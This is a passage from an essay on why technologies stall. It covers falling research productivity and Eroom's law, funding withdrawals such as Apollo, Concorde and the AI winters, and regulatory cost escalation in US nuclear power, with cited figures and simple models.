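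Wheat and cotton are exceptions, since their yields grew steadily for long periods with roughly constant research effort, as Clancy notes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Clancy also describes a 2020 master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu that found the general pattern in machine learning, where the number of computer vision researchers grew about tenfold with no visible increase in the rate of progress.

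Research on chips has many goals besides packing in more transistors, so some of the measured decline in research productivity may be an error. Clancy argues that the error would have to be enormous to explain the whole decline. For research on transistor density to be as productive as ever, its share of all chip research would have had to fall from 100 per cent in 1970 to about 5 per cent.

Another objection is that nobody should expect a fixed number of researchers to produce exponential growth. In Clancy's example, a cook who invents one recipe a year adds 10 per cent to a stock of ten recipes but only 1 per cent to a stock of a hundred, even though inventing a recipe has become no harder. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is the relevant question for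 a forecaster extending an exponential trend.

The chip figures also suggest what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose research productivity falls because earlier progress has used up the easier ideas, so that it is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the number of transistors on a chip. A grew by 35 per cent a year while productivity fell by 6.8 per cent, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. With a constant number of researchers, growth t years later would be

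g(t) = 35% / (1 + 0.068t)

That gives 21 per cent after ten years and 15 per cent after twenty. The trend would keep slowing but never quite stop, unlike an S-curve, which levels off as it approaches its ceiling. The two would be hard to tell apart on a graph of the first few years.

The same mechanism appears in drug discovery, where spending has not grown enough to offset it. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. Researchers call this *Eroom's law*, "Moore" spelled backwards, because many of their tools became far cheaper over the same period. The cost of DNA sequencing, for example, fell even faster than the cost of computing.

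The usual explanation is that the industry picked the low-hanging fruit first. *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a 2016 paper on the causes of Eroom's law, argues that people who give this explanation rarely say what the fruit is and may underestimate how hard the old discoveries were. Competition from effective older drugs also makes new drugs less valuable, but no harder to find.

The paper puts more weight on how well laboratory tests predict what a drug will do in patients. Small differences in that accuracy matter a great deal when only a few candidates in thousands are any good. This would explain why cheaper tools helped so little, since a laboratory that screens ten times as many molecules with a misleading test mostly finds more molecules that will fail. The 2026 review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reports that about 90 per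 cent of the drugs that enter human trials fail, and that failures account for about three-quarters of the cost of a new drug.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the newest challenge to Bloom and colleagues. It matched patents to nearly all American firms from 1977 to 2021 and found that patents per research dollar had risen. In the late 1970s a firm that raised its research spending by 10 per cent could expect about 2.6 per cent more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.8 per cent. The link between a firm's patents and growth in its sales per worker was as strong as before. The growth that patents did not account for declined, which might reflect changes in regulation or competition, or ideas spreading less easily between firms.

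This weakens the case that the whole economy is running out of ideas, but it mostly doesn't affect the evidence on chips and crops, because those studies counted transistors and bushels directly. A patent shows only that somebody thought an idea was worth protecting, so a firm can collect more patents every year without its product improving any faster.

### Whether the next design arrives on time

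Kurzweil's reply to Modis amounts to stacking S-curves, each steeper than the one before. Fisher and Severini note that Kurzweil took the idea from computer hardware and extended it to the whole history of the universe. Some researchers similarly model AI capability as a product of several S-curves.

If each design's ceiling is c times the last one's, and a new design takes over every T years, performance grows in the long run at a rate of ln(c)/T a year. Quadrupling the ceiling every 30 years gives 4.6 per cent. If the next design takes 60 years to arrive, the rate halves, and most of the extra 30 years look like a plateau. The argument therefore assumes that inventors will maintain both the size and the timing of the jumps to keep growth exponential, and improve on at least one of them to accelerate it. Critics object that nothing guarantees either.

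Kurzweil's side can reasonably reply that successor designs are hard to imagine beforehand, so people who list the obstacles to progress tend to leave out the ways around them. Forecasters have often predicted the end of a trend too early. Astral Codex Ten cites United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off in countries where they kept falling, and official energy forecasts that year after year showed the growth of solar power stopping.

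Chips support Kurzweil's argument better. Engineers had been building parallel computers for decades before clock speeds stalled, so the replacement needed no new invention. Customers were already buying huge numbers of chips and wanted more computing in any form. Kurzweil also tracks calculations per second per dollar, a measure broad enough to hide most of the change in design. A forecast made in 2000 by extending the clock-speed trend would have been badly wrong within five years. Even the broad trend was not automatic, since keeping transistor counts on schedule took an 18-fold increase in research.

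Jets replaced propellers and kept airspeed rising, but no later design replaced jets in the same way. The jet engine was ready as propellers reached their limit, and governments at war were willing to pay almost any price for it. Jets raised top speed about fourfold, so a successor to the SR-71 would have had to reach some 14,000 km/h to continue the pattern, well beyond even the X-43A. Engineers had at least the beginnings of a design, but the military could photograph the ground from satellites, and airlines had little use for such speeds.

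## When money and demand are withdrawn

Nobody built a faster successor to the SR-71, mainly because nobody wanted to pay for one. The development or use of a working technology can stop for lack of money in three ways. The only customer may leave, as the US government did after Apollo. Running costs may rise above what users will pay, as happened with Concorde. Or investors may stop believing in returns that have not yet arrived, as they did with artificial intelligence in the late 1980s. Most cases involve more than one of these.

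### Apollo and its only customer

The US government paid for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. In November 1962 President Kennedy told James Webb, the head of NASA, that he was "not that interested in space" and that the race was what justified the spending.

NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4 per cent in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. It was down to 1.9 per cent in 1970 and below 1 per cent by 1975. In August 1968, eleven months before the landing, NASA's administrator, James Webb, limited production of the Saturn V to fifteen rockets, and the factories started to run down.

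In January 1970 NASA cancelled Apollo 20 because it needed the rocket to launch the Skylab space station. In September it cancelled two more landings, which saved only about $40 million in the next year's budget, just over 1 per cent of NASA's total. The saving was small because NASA had already bought most of the hardware. Parts of the two Saturn Vs left over are now museum exhibits. President Nixon also turned down proposals for a Moon base and flights to Mars, and in 1972 he approved the space shuttle, which could not leave low Earth orbit.

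Artemis depends on the same customer, though for less money. NASA's entire budget is now about 0.35 per cent of federal spending. In February 2026 the agency changed Artemis III from the programme's first Moon landing to a test of docking with the commercial landers in Earth orbit. Officials expect to launch it in mid-2027 (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026) but have not set a firm date (Wall, *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight*, 2026). NASA still aims to land on the Moon in 2028.

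Unlike during Apollo, NASA pays fixed prices for its lunar landers, and the companies building them, SpaceX and Blue Origin, add money of their own. Both also sell launches to other customers, so if NASA lost interest again, their rockets would probably survive, unlike the Saturn V. The landers probably would not, because nobody else is buying trips to the lunar surface on that scale.

### Concorde

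Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, Concorde, together, and by the early 1970s airlines had taken options on more than 70. In January 1973 Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs, and most of the others followed. The two countries built 20 aircraft, six of them for testing. British Airways and Air France took seven each, on very generous terms from their governments, and no other airline bought one.

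Fuel was part of the reason. Concorde's full tank of about 119,500 litres took 100 passengers about 7,200 km, or 17 litres per passenger for every 100 km. An early Boeing 747 used about 6. The price of oil then roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

Noise was the other reason. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. According to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026), it did so because of noise complaints in surveys. The ban closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles to supersonic flights, and Concorde lacked the range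 to cross the Pacific. In 1979–80 Braniff flew Concordes between Washington and Dallas below the speed of sound, which lost most of their speed advantage.

It is hard to say how much the ban mattered, because oil prices rose the same year. The Soviet Union flew its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, over thinly populated land with no such ban, and Aeroflot still stopped after 55 passenger flights. This suggests that costs alone could have been enough to end supersonic passenger service, but the evidence is weak because the Tu-144 was also unreliable.

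Fuel did less to end the service than it had done to limit sales. In the late 1990s a return ticket between London and New York cost about $8,000. The fuel for one seat on a full flight, about 925 litres each way, would have cost roughly $200 at 2003 prices. The bigger problem was the size of the fleet. The average cost of carrying a passenger is

c = v + F/N

where v is the extra cost of each passenger, F is the yearly cost of keeping the fleet fit to fly, and N is the number of passengers a year. F included specialist engineers, spare parts that no other aircraft used, and safety support from the manufacturer. Much of that costs nearly as much for a dozen aircraft as for two hundred.

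In July 2000 an Air France Concorde crashed near Paris, killing 113 people. Air France and British Airways modified their remaining Concordes, at some expense, and put them back into service in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks had cut demand for transatlantic travel. In April 2003 both airlines announced that they would stop flying Concorde, and British Airways carried its last Concorde passengers that October.

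The American ban may end soon. *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA proposed on 30 June 2026 to replace the ban with a noise limit, and that an executive order requires final standards by mid-2027. The FAA argues that technical advances have eliminated the boom, according to *Trump Administration Seeks To End 50-Year Ban on Supersonic Flights Over America* (Funk, 2026). That claim seems too strong. NASA's X-59, a single-seat research aircraft, still makes a quieter "sonic thump" (quoted in *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*, Rowe, 2026).

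The best-known proposed successor is Overture, an airliner from the American company Boom Supersonic. Funk gives its New York to London flight time as 3 hours 40 minutes, about ten minutes longer than a typical Concorde flight. Repealing the ban would open routes over land and so raise N, but it would not reduce v or F.

### Machine translation and the 1966 report

Governments can also abandon a technology while it is still being developed. This has happened to AI more than once, and researchers call a period when funding and interest collapse an *AI winter*.

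American agencies began paying for machine translation in the 1950s, mostly because they wanted to read Russian science. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated a small set of carefully chosen Russian sentences. The head of the Georgetown project predicted that computers would produce useful translations within about five years.

By 1964 the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which coordinated their spending on machine translation through a joint group, wanted a review. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, began by asking whether anyone needed machine translation. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the committee found that one government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in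 an average month. It also found that an Air Force unit that had people correct its machine translations took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65.

Leaving the machine output uncorrected saved time, but readers then took about twice as long to read it. Suppose a human translation costs H, a machine translation costs M, and the extra reading time costs r per reader. The human translation is cheaper overall once the number of readers passes (H − M)/r, which the committee put at about 20. So its case was partly about demand, since even a working machine would have had to compete with cheap translators who were short of work.

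Hutchins thinks the committee was right about the quality of the translations but unfair in places. It considered only the American government's need to read Russian. It also compared the output of general-purpose systems with that of the 1954 demonstration, for which the builders had picked the sentences. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six saw no difference, yet the committee stressed the complaints.

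Government support for machine translation research in the United States then ended for about twenty years. But in a longer history, *Machine Translation*, Hutchins says most research funding stopped for a decade. ALPAC put past spending at $20 million over ten years, but that included computer equipment and some unrelated linguistics. Hutchins estimates $12–13 million.

The funding cuts went further than Pierce wanted. In a statement printed at the front of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee's *Language and Machines* (1966), he asked for $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. By Hutchins's estimate, that was about twice what machine translation had been getting each year. His colleagues had asked him for the statement because they feared that officials who read only the report would stop funding language research altogether.

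Some projects continued, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. The Texas group resumed in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. Research also continued in Europe and Japan. Peter Toma, who had left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed his own system into Systran, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970.

### The disputed winter of the 1970s

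AI's founders had promised far more than translation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Turing Award, predicted that within much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job a person did in an organisation.

By 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and researchers at Edinburgh were pressing it to buy an expensive American computer. It asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) divided AI into advanced automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. Lighthill thought the first two had clear aims and had made some respectable progress, though less than people had expected. He found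 the results of the bridge work more disappointing and saw little reason to fund it.

The overview that now accompanies the report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders. It lasted almost a decade, until a meeting in 1982 led to a large new government programme. The historian Thomas Haigh is more sceptical about the report's influence. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, which would mean the council had largely made its decision beforehand.

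In the United States most of the money came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, which became DARPA in 1972. A 1969 law restricted the department to research with direct military use. ARPA's payments to the three leading universities, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, hardly fell, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), but the agency wanted more reports and more tangible results. It also moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. Researchers could no longer count on getting what they asked for. Russell, an official at the agency, told John McCarthy of Stanford in August 1975 that his proposal called for "considerably greater" funding than was available (Russell 1975).

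DARPA's speech programme is the clearest example of a funding cut. From 1971, the agency spent $3 million a year for five years developing computers that could understand connected speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems. Some of DARPA's managers decided the programme had failed, and the agency dropped plans for another five years of funding. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

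The research survived because IBM kept paying for it. James and Janet Baker, two of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, moved to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems. In 1997 Dragon released dictation software that had a 23,000-word vocabulary and used statistical methods James Baker had pioneered in the DARPA programme.

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, and books mentioned AI more often every year. These trends are good evidence of interest in AI but weaker evidence of funding, since joining a society costs little. The safest reading is that particular funders cut particular projects, sometimes severely, while the field as a whole kept growing.

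### The crash after 1987

Nobody disputes that the second AI winter happened. In the 1980s, companies bought AI mostly as *expert systems*. An engineer built one by interviewing a human expert and turning the answers into a few hundred if-then rules, which a program applied to new cases. The best-known, XCON, started with 480 rules and worked out the parts needed for each order at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC said XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

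Governments joined in, partly from fear of a Japanese programme to build a new generation of computers. In 1983 DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme, committing $1 billion over ten years. It promised an automated assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI rose by 49 per cent in 1985 and 60 per cent in 1986, to $252 million. The Defense Department supplied more than four-fifths of it.

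Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, warned in 1984 that the high expectations for AI would end in disaster. In his worst case, much of which later happened, driverless vehicles failed, AI companies folded and researchers renamed their projects to get money.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in 1987. These machines were expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Ordinary workstations from Sun Microsystems and others improved quickly and soon ran the same programs for much less money. Lisp Machines Inc., one of two makers that had come out of MIT, went bankrupt in 1987, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993.

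The decline of expert systems was slower and came from the cost of upkeep. Their rules had to be updated whenever a company's products or business changed. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems by 1989. Even if each cost the company $150,000 a year, the total would be about $9 million, well below the claimed savings. But few companies had savings of that size, and a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Many found they had to hire new experts to maintain systems that were meant to replace experts.

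Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both started as doubtful ideas, became impressive laboratory prototypes, and reached the market through companies with close ties to universities. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, and their products became standard in almost every large firm.

DARPA gave up on the driverless vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leaders turned towards high-performance computing for science. An archived Wikipedia article, *AI winter*, dates the cancellation of new AI spending under Strategic Computing to 1988. However, federal figures show that total spending still rose, by 2 per cent in 1987 and 7 per cent in 1988. But for companies that had hired and borrowed expecting 50 per cent growth, a sudden levelling-off could do almost as much damage as a cut.

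The size of the fall in funding afterwards is harder to establish. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell 37 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. But over the same years the agency spent large sums on applied AI under other headings, including about $60 million in 1995 on a programme for intelligent systems and software. The North American market for expert systems was still worth about $250 million a year in the late 1990s.

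Estimates of how long the slump lasted vary just as much. Wikipedia has dated it from 1987 to 1993, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010 books mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak. Word counts probably exaggerate the decline, because researchers avoided the name. Those working on neural networks, which today's AI models are built on, described their work as machine learning or pattern recognition. Work on speech continued throughout, as did Carnegie Mellon's research on driverless cars, which DARPA had also funded. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

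### Frey on economies that stop searching

Research on neural networks survived the winter partly because no single funder could end it. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, makes a similar argument about countries in *How Progress Ends* (2025). He argues that new technologies come from decentralised search, in which many people try different things and can go elsewhere for money if one backer refuses, whereas scaling up a technology that already works rewards coordination and large organisations. A country can grow quickly for decades by scaling, then stall when it runs out of known technologies to scale, because its institutions leave little room to search for new ones.

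A strange idea is more likely to get money when many funders judge it independently. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of convincing any one funder. With 20 independent funders, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the 20 all copy one another, the chance is still 5 per cent. The three agencies that funded machine translation had coordinated their spending and relied on one committee, so they behaved much like a single funder.

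Frey's main cases span more than a thousand years. China made cast iron and printed books long before Europe did, under a state that could impose change from the top, but later lost its lead. Publishers Weekly's review of the book, *How Progress Ends*, contrasts this with the United States from the Industrial Revolution onwards, where inventors could seek private or public funding for long shots. The Soviet Union industrialised fast by building large plants, often on Western designs, but fell behind in computing. Japan grew rapidly by perfecting products such as cars and consumer electronics, then slowed. Frey thinks the United States is now at risk from corporate monopoly and China from central control. He expects a "productivity plateau" rather than an AI-driven boom, according to Claremont Review of Books' *Freedom and the Future*.

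The most serious objection is that the theory can use the same cause to explain opposite results. Waber, in *A Decent Book that Could Have Been Great*, complains that Frey credits cartels with Germany's fast industrial growth in the nineteenth century and blames them for slow growth in the United States. Frey could reply that cartels help a country copy the leader and hurt one that has to invent, but this does not obviously work, because both countries were catching up with Britain for most of that century. To predict anything, the theory would need a way to measure in advance how close a country is to exhausting the technologies it can copy. Waber also disputes Frey's claim that growth after the Second World War never matched nineteenth-century growth, because growth from 1945 to 1979 was the fastest in history.

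Frey's argument is more persuasive for a single field, where it is possible to count the funders and see whether they make decisions together.

### A test for withdrawal

A technology that works, or that researchers are still improving, can stop for lack of money when four conditions hold:

1. What users pay does not cover the cost of running and maintaining it, so somebody else has to make up the difference or the service ends.
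2. The people making up the difference are few, or they follow one another closely enough to leave together.
3. Their reason for paying can expire. They may have wanted one particular achievement, or someone may have promised them results by a certain date.
4. They have something else that serves well enough.

| Technology | Who paid | What they wanted | What they could use instead | Length of the gap |
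|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed Moon flight | US government | To beat the Soviet Union | Robotic probes, flights in low orbit | 53 years |
| Concorde | Passengers of two airlines | A faster crossing | Ordinary jets | 23 years so far |
| Machine translation | Three US agencies, acting together | Cheap translation of Russian | Human translators | 10 to 20 years |
| DARPA's speech programme | DARPA | A set target within five years | Keyboards | 8 years |
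| Lisp machines | Laboratories and companies, many with defence money | The fastest way to run Lisp | Ordinary workstations | Permanent |
| Expert systems | Many companies, following the same few examples | Savings on skilled staff | The staff they already had | Decline without a full stop |

The first condition matters most. Relational databases depended on outside money at first, but customers were soon paying more than the software cost to maintain, and after that no single backer could have ended them. A technology can begin to meet the condition late, as Concorde did. British Airways made an operating profit on the aircraft for much of the 1980s and 1990s, until passenger numbers fell and upkeep costs rose.

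The SR-71, which is not in the table, meets all four conditions. It had no paying users, the US government covered its whole cost, the Cold War ended, and satellites could photograph the same ground. Fighter aircraft meet only the first two, and governments have kept buying better ones for a century because the reason for buying them does not expire and no substitute has been good enough. Meeting only the first two conditions is therefore a weak sign that a technology will stall or regress.

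The test identifies technologies that are exposed, but it cannot give the chance that money will be withdrawn in a given year, because money was withdrawn in all six cases in the table. It is also a poor guide to how long a gap will last, which seems to depend more on whether somebody else keeps working on the problem. IBM continued its work on speech recognition after DARPA left, and the field had improved by the time DARPA returned. Nobody kept building Moon rockets, so NASA had to pay for most of a new one.

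## Regulation and public opposition

Governments can also stop a technology that people are still willing to pay for, by banning it or attaching conditions that make it too expensive. The American ban on supersonic flight over land is a small example. Nuclear power is a much bigger one, and researchers have argued for decades about how much of its trouble regulators caused.

### Nuclear power in the United States

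Because nuclear fuel is cheap and plants are expensive, the price of nuclear electricity depends mostly on how quickly and cheaply a company can build the plant. In the 1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated reactors, planned for a thousand of them by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*. By 1973 it had lowered its forecasts, but it still expected reactors to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity in 2000, as Jeffrey Heninger notes in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. They have supplied about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

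After 1978, American utilities did not start building another reactor until 2013. They finished dozens already under construction, so nuclear output kept growing through the 1980s. But no reactor begun after 1978 produced power until Vogtle 3 in Georgia, in 2023. Heninger calls this a 45-year gap, though he acknowledges that he counts from the start of one plant to the completion of another. The gap between construction starts was 35 years.

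Reactor costs had been rising well before new orders stopped. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a study of several countries' nuclear policies, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. The plants that took longest and cost the most were those under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* reports that some of them took 13 to 17 years to build and cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

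Engineers had expected nuclear plants to become cheaper as more were built. The *learning rate* is the proportion by which cost falls with each doubling of the total built, and forecasts for nuclear power usually assume 1 to 10 per cent. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) estimated a rate of −115 per cent from the costs of 107 American plants. At that rate, each doubling of capacity multiplied the cost per kilowatt by 2.15, and three doublings multiplied it by about ten. Because an average might hide improvement in particular designs, the paper also separately examined the four standard designs with the most capacity. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

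### The regulatory ratchet

Heninger blames a *regulatory ratchet*, in which an agency keeps adding rules and rarely removes any. Regulators have an incentive to behave this way. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that people blame regulators when something they approved goes wrong, give them little credit when it goes well, and seldom hold them accountable for rejecting something good.

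American radiation rules, which require operators to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", may have made the ratchet worse. In a 2021 review of Jack Devanney's book on the nuclear industry's failures, Crawford argued that this standard has no natural stopping point. What is reasonable depends partly on what a plant can afford, so if reactors became cheaper than coal, regulators could require more protection until the savings were gone. This is a theory about incentives, and it is hard to show that regulators actually made decisions this way.

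New rules do the most damage when they arrive halfway through construction. Engineers have to redraw the plans and crews have to tear out finished work while other trades stand idle, and the owner pays interest the whole time. If a company spends its money evenly over T years at an interest rate r, interest multiplies the cost by

(e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

At an interest rate of 7 per cent a year after inflation, interest during construction adds about 20 per cent to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and 57 per cent to the cost of one that takes twelve.

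Public opposition contributed to nuclear power's stall in the United States. In the early 1960s local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They could not get a national ban through Congress, even after the Three Mile Island accident. AI Impacts leaves open whether activists deliberately used safety rules to slow the industry down or whether the regulator had no reason to care if anyone built a plant.

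Elsewhere voters and politicians acted more directly. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to revive nuclear power, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in a referendum months after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. Fukushima also led the German government to abandon nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. The French government, by contrast, announced a huge programme of reactor building in 1974 without a debate in parliament.

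### How much of the cost regulation explains

France is a useful comparison because its regulation was stable. The state utility built 58 reactors from the early 1970s onwards, ordered them in large batches and changed the design only between batches. Even so, Grubler (2009) found in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* that the cost per kilowatt, adjusted for inflation, more than tripled between the first generation and the last. The average construction time doubled, from 63 months to 126. The utility had moved from 900-megawatt to 1,500-megawatt reactors to save money, but the larger reactors were more complicated to build and the savings never came.

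Some of the increase in French reactor costs may be an artefact of the data. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used newly published figures from the French national auditor and concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the increase. Larger reactors did cost more, but the paper found evidence that experience reduced costs among reactors of the same size and type.

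*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) is the broadest challenge to pessimists about nuclear costs. It covers the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those built in the world, and concludes that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. The American experience was an outlier, while in South Korea costs fell continuously. A summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, links this fall to the country's decision to import large proven reactors and have a single utility design, build and run them all. Even in the United States, one Florida reactor took only six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt.

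Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected nearly all of this. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era, and that its figures came from the utility itself, with no independent audit. They also thought the early American plants were irrelevant, because these were either small demonstration units or reactors that manufacturers sold at a fixed price in the mid-1960s. Utilities soon found that the fixed prices were a poor guide to the cost of later plants. An unrealistically low starting price also exaggerates the ninefold American increase.

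Koomey and colleagues' main complaint was that Lovering and colleagues used *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in one night, with no interest. The measure works for comparing engineering designs, but it is a poor choice for this dispute. Delay is one of the main ways that changing rules raise costs, and overnight cost leaves out most of the cost of delay. The French auditor's figures had a similar problem. Koomey and colleagues put the programme's cost at €106 billion with interest, compared with the €73 billion that Lovering and colleagues relied on.

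Eash-Gates and colleagues examined which parts of a plant had become more expensive. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the increase came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, and the rest from the reactor, the structures and the labour to install them. Workers were also getting less done. According to interviews from the period, they were unproductive for about three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, or because several crews were trying to work in the same space.

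Eash-Gates and colleagues also estimated what caused the cost of one component, the airtight containment building around the reactor, to rise from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 per cent of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, about 30 per cent to research and redesign, and about 40 per cent to other slowdowns on site.

The figure for safety is better treated as a minimum, because other categories also include costs related to safety or regulation. The redesign let the reactor cool itself in an emergency without an operator, but it required a steel shell five times as thick. The "other slowdowns" include low morale, which the US government's cost database attributes partly to the large number of new rules. However, the containment building directly accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's cost, and the shares might differ elsewhere.

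That database also described two model plants of the same type, both entering service in 1987. One represented good construction experience and cost $1.46 billion before interest, and the other represented the median and cost $2.53 billion. Both had the same regulator, so something else must explain much of the 74 per cent difference. Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026) modelled the gap in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*. They attributed 48 per cent of it to work that crews had to redo, 30 per cent to low productivity, 18 per cent to extra interest and the rest to late supplies. They held the regulator responsible for 36 per cent of the repeated work, or 17 per cent of the whole gap. That share depends on values they chose for the competence of the designers and builders, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

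The third explanation, weak demand, helps explain how many plants utilities built more than what each one cost. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year in the decades before 1973 and by less than half that afterwards. The 1960s plan for a thousand one-gigawatt reactors would have produced about 6,100 terawatt-hours a year with the reactors running 70 per cent of the time. The whole country generated about 3,800 in 2000, from every source, so the plan was impossible with or without a regulatory ratchet. Koomey and colleagues add that utilities had made 40 per cent of their cancellations before Three Mile Island. France also overestimated demand, forecasting 750 terawatt-hours for 2000 and using 430.

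Comparing France and the United States gives a crude estimate of how much regulation raised reactor costs. If big, complicated reactors become three times as expensive even under a settled regulator, then regulation, inexperienced utilities and poor management together explain the remaining factor of three in the American ninefold rise. Regulation alone would then account for less than half of the American increase in proportional terms. It may still have been decisive, because utilities might have bought some reactors in the 1980s at three times the old price, but they bought none at nine times.

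### The attempt to start again

The US government is now trying to loosen its regulation of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. The stated goal was to quadruple nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050. Technology companies that need electricity for data centres support a nuclear revival, and TIME's *What Happens When Big Tech Goes Nuclear?* (2025) describes Silicon Valley as betting on it.

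Critics of the nuclear revival think regulators are giving up too much. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) defends the existing radiation standards and accuses the government of weakening nuclear safety for the sake of AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the revival almost exclusively serves AI's demand for power.

Faster licensing may not be enough to bring costs down. The two new reactors at Vogtle had a combined licence, which was meant to settle safety questions before construction and prevent the late changes of the 1970s. The budget was $14 billion, but the plant cost more than twice that. Builders at Vogtle and at a similar project in South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than the industry's guidelines assumed, according to Eash-Gates and colleagues. The owners of the South Carolina plant abandoned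 it in 2017 after spending $9 billion. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021) attributes the trouble to large reactors being inherently hard to scale up, and to a decades-long break that left American companies short of expertise and equipment.

### Smaller cases

AI Impacts has looked for other technologies that people held back despite large apparent gains. One is *geoengineering*, in particular a proposal to cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, wrote in its favour, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year.

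Between 2010 and 2023, researchers planned two outdoor geoengineering experiments and carried out neither. Most climate scientists opposed such work, which made it hard to fund, and environmental groups, sometimes together with indigenous groups, persuaded advisory committees and governments to refuse permission. Stopping the experiments did not require a law against geoengineering. The barrier may be weakening, since a British government agency set aside about £57 million in 2025 for research that includes small outdoor trials.

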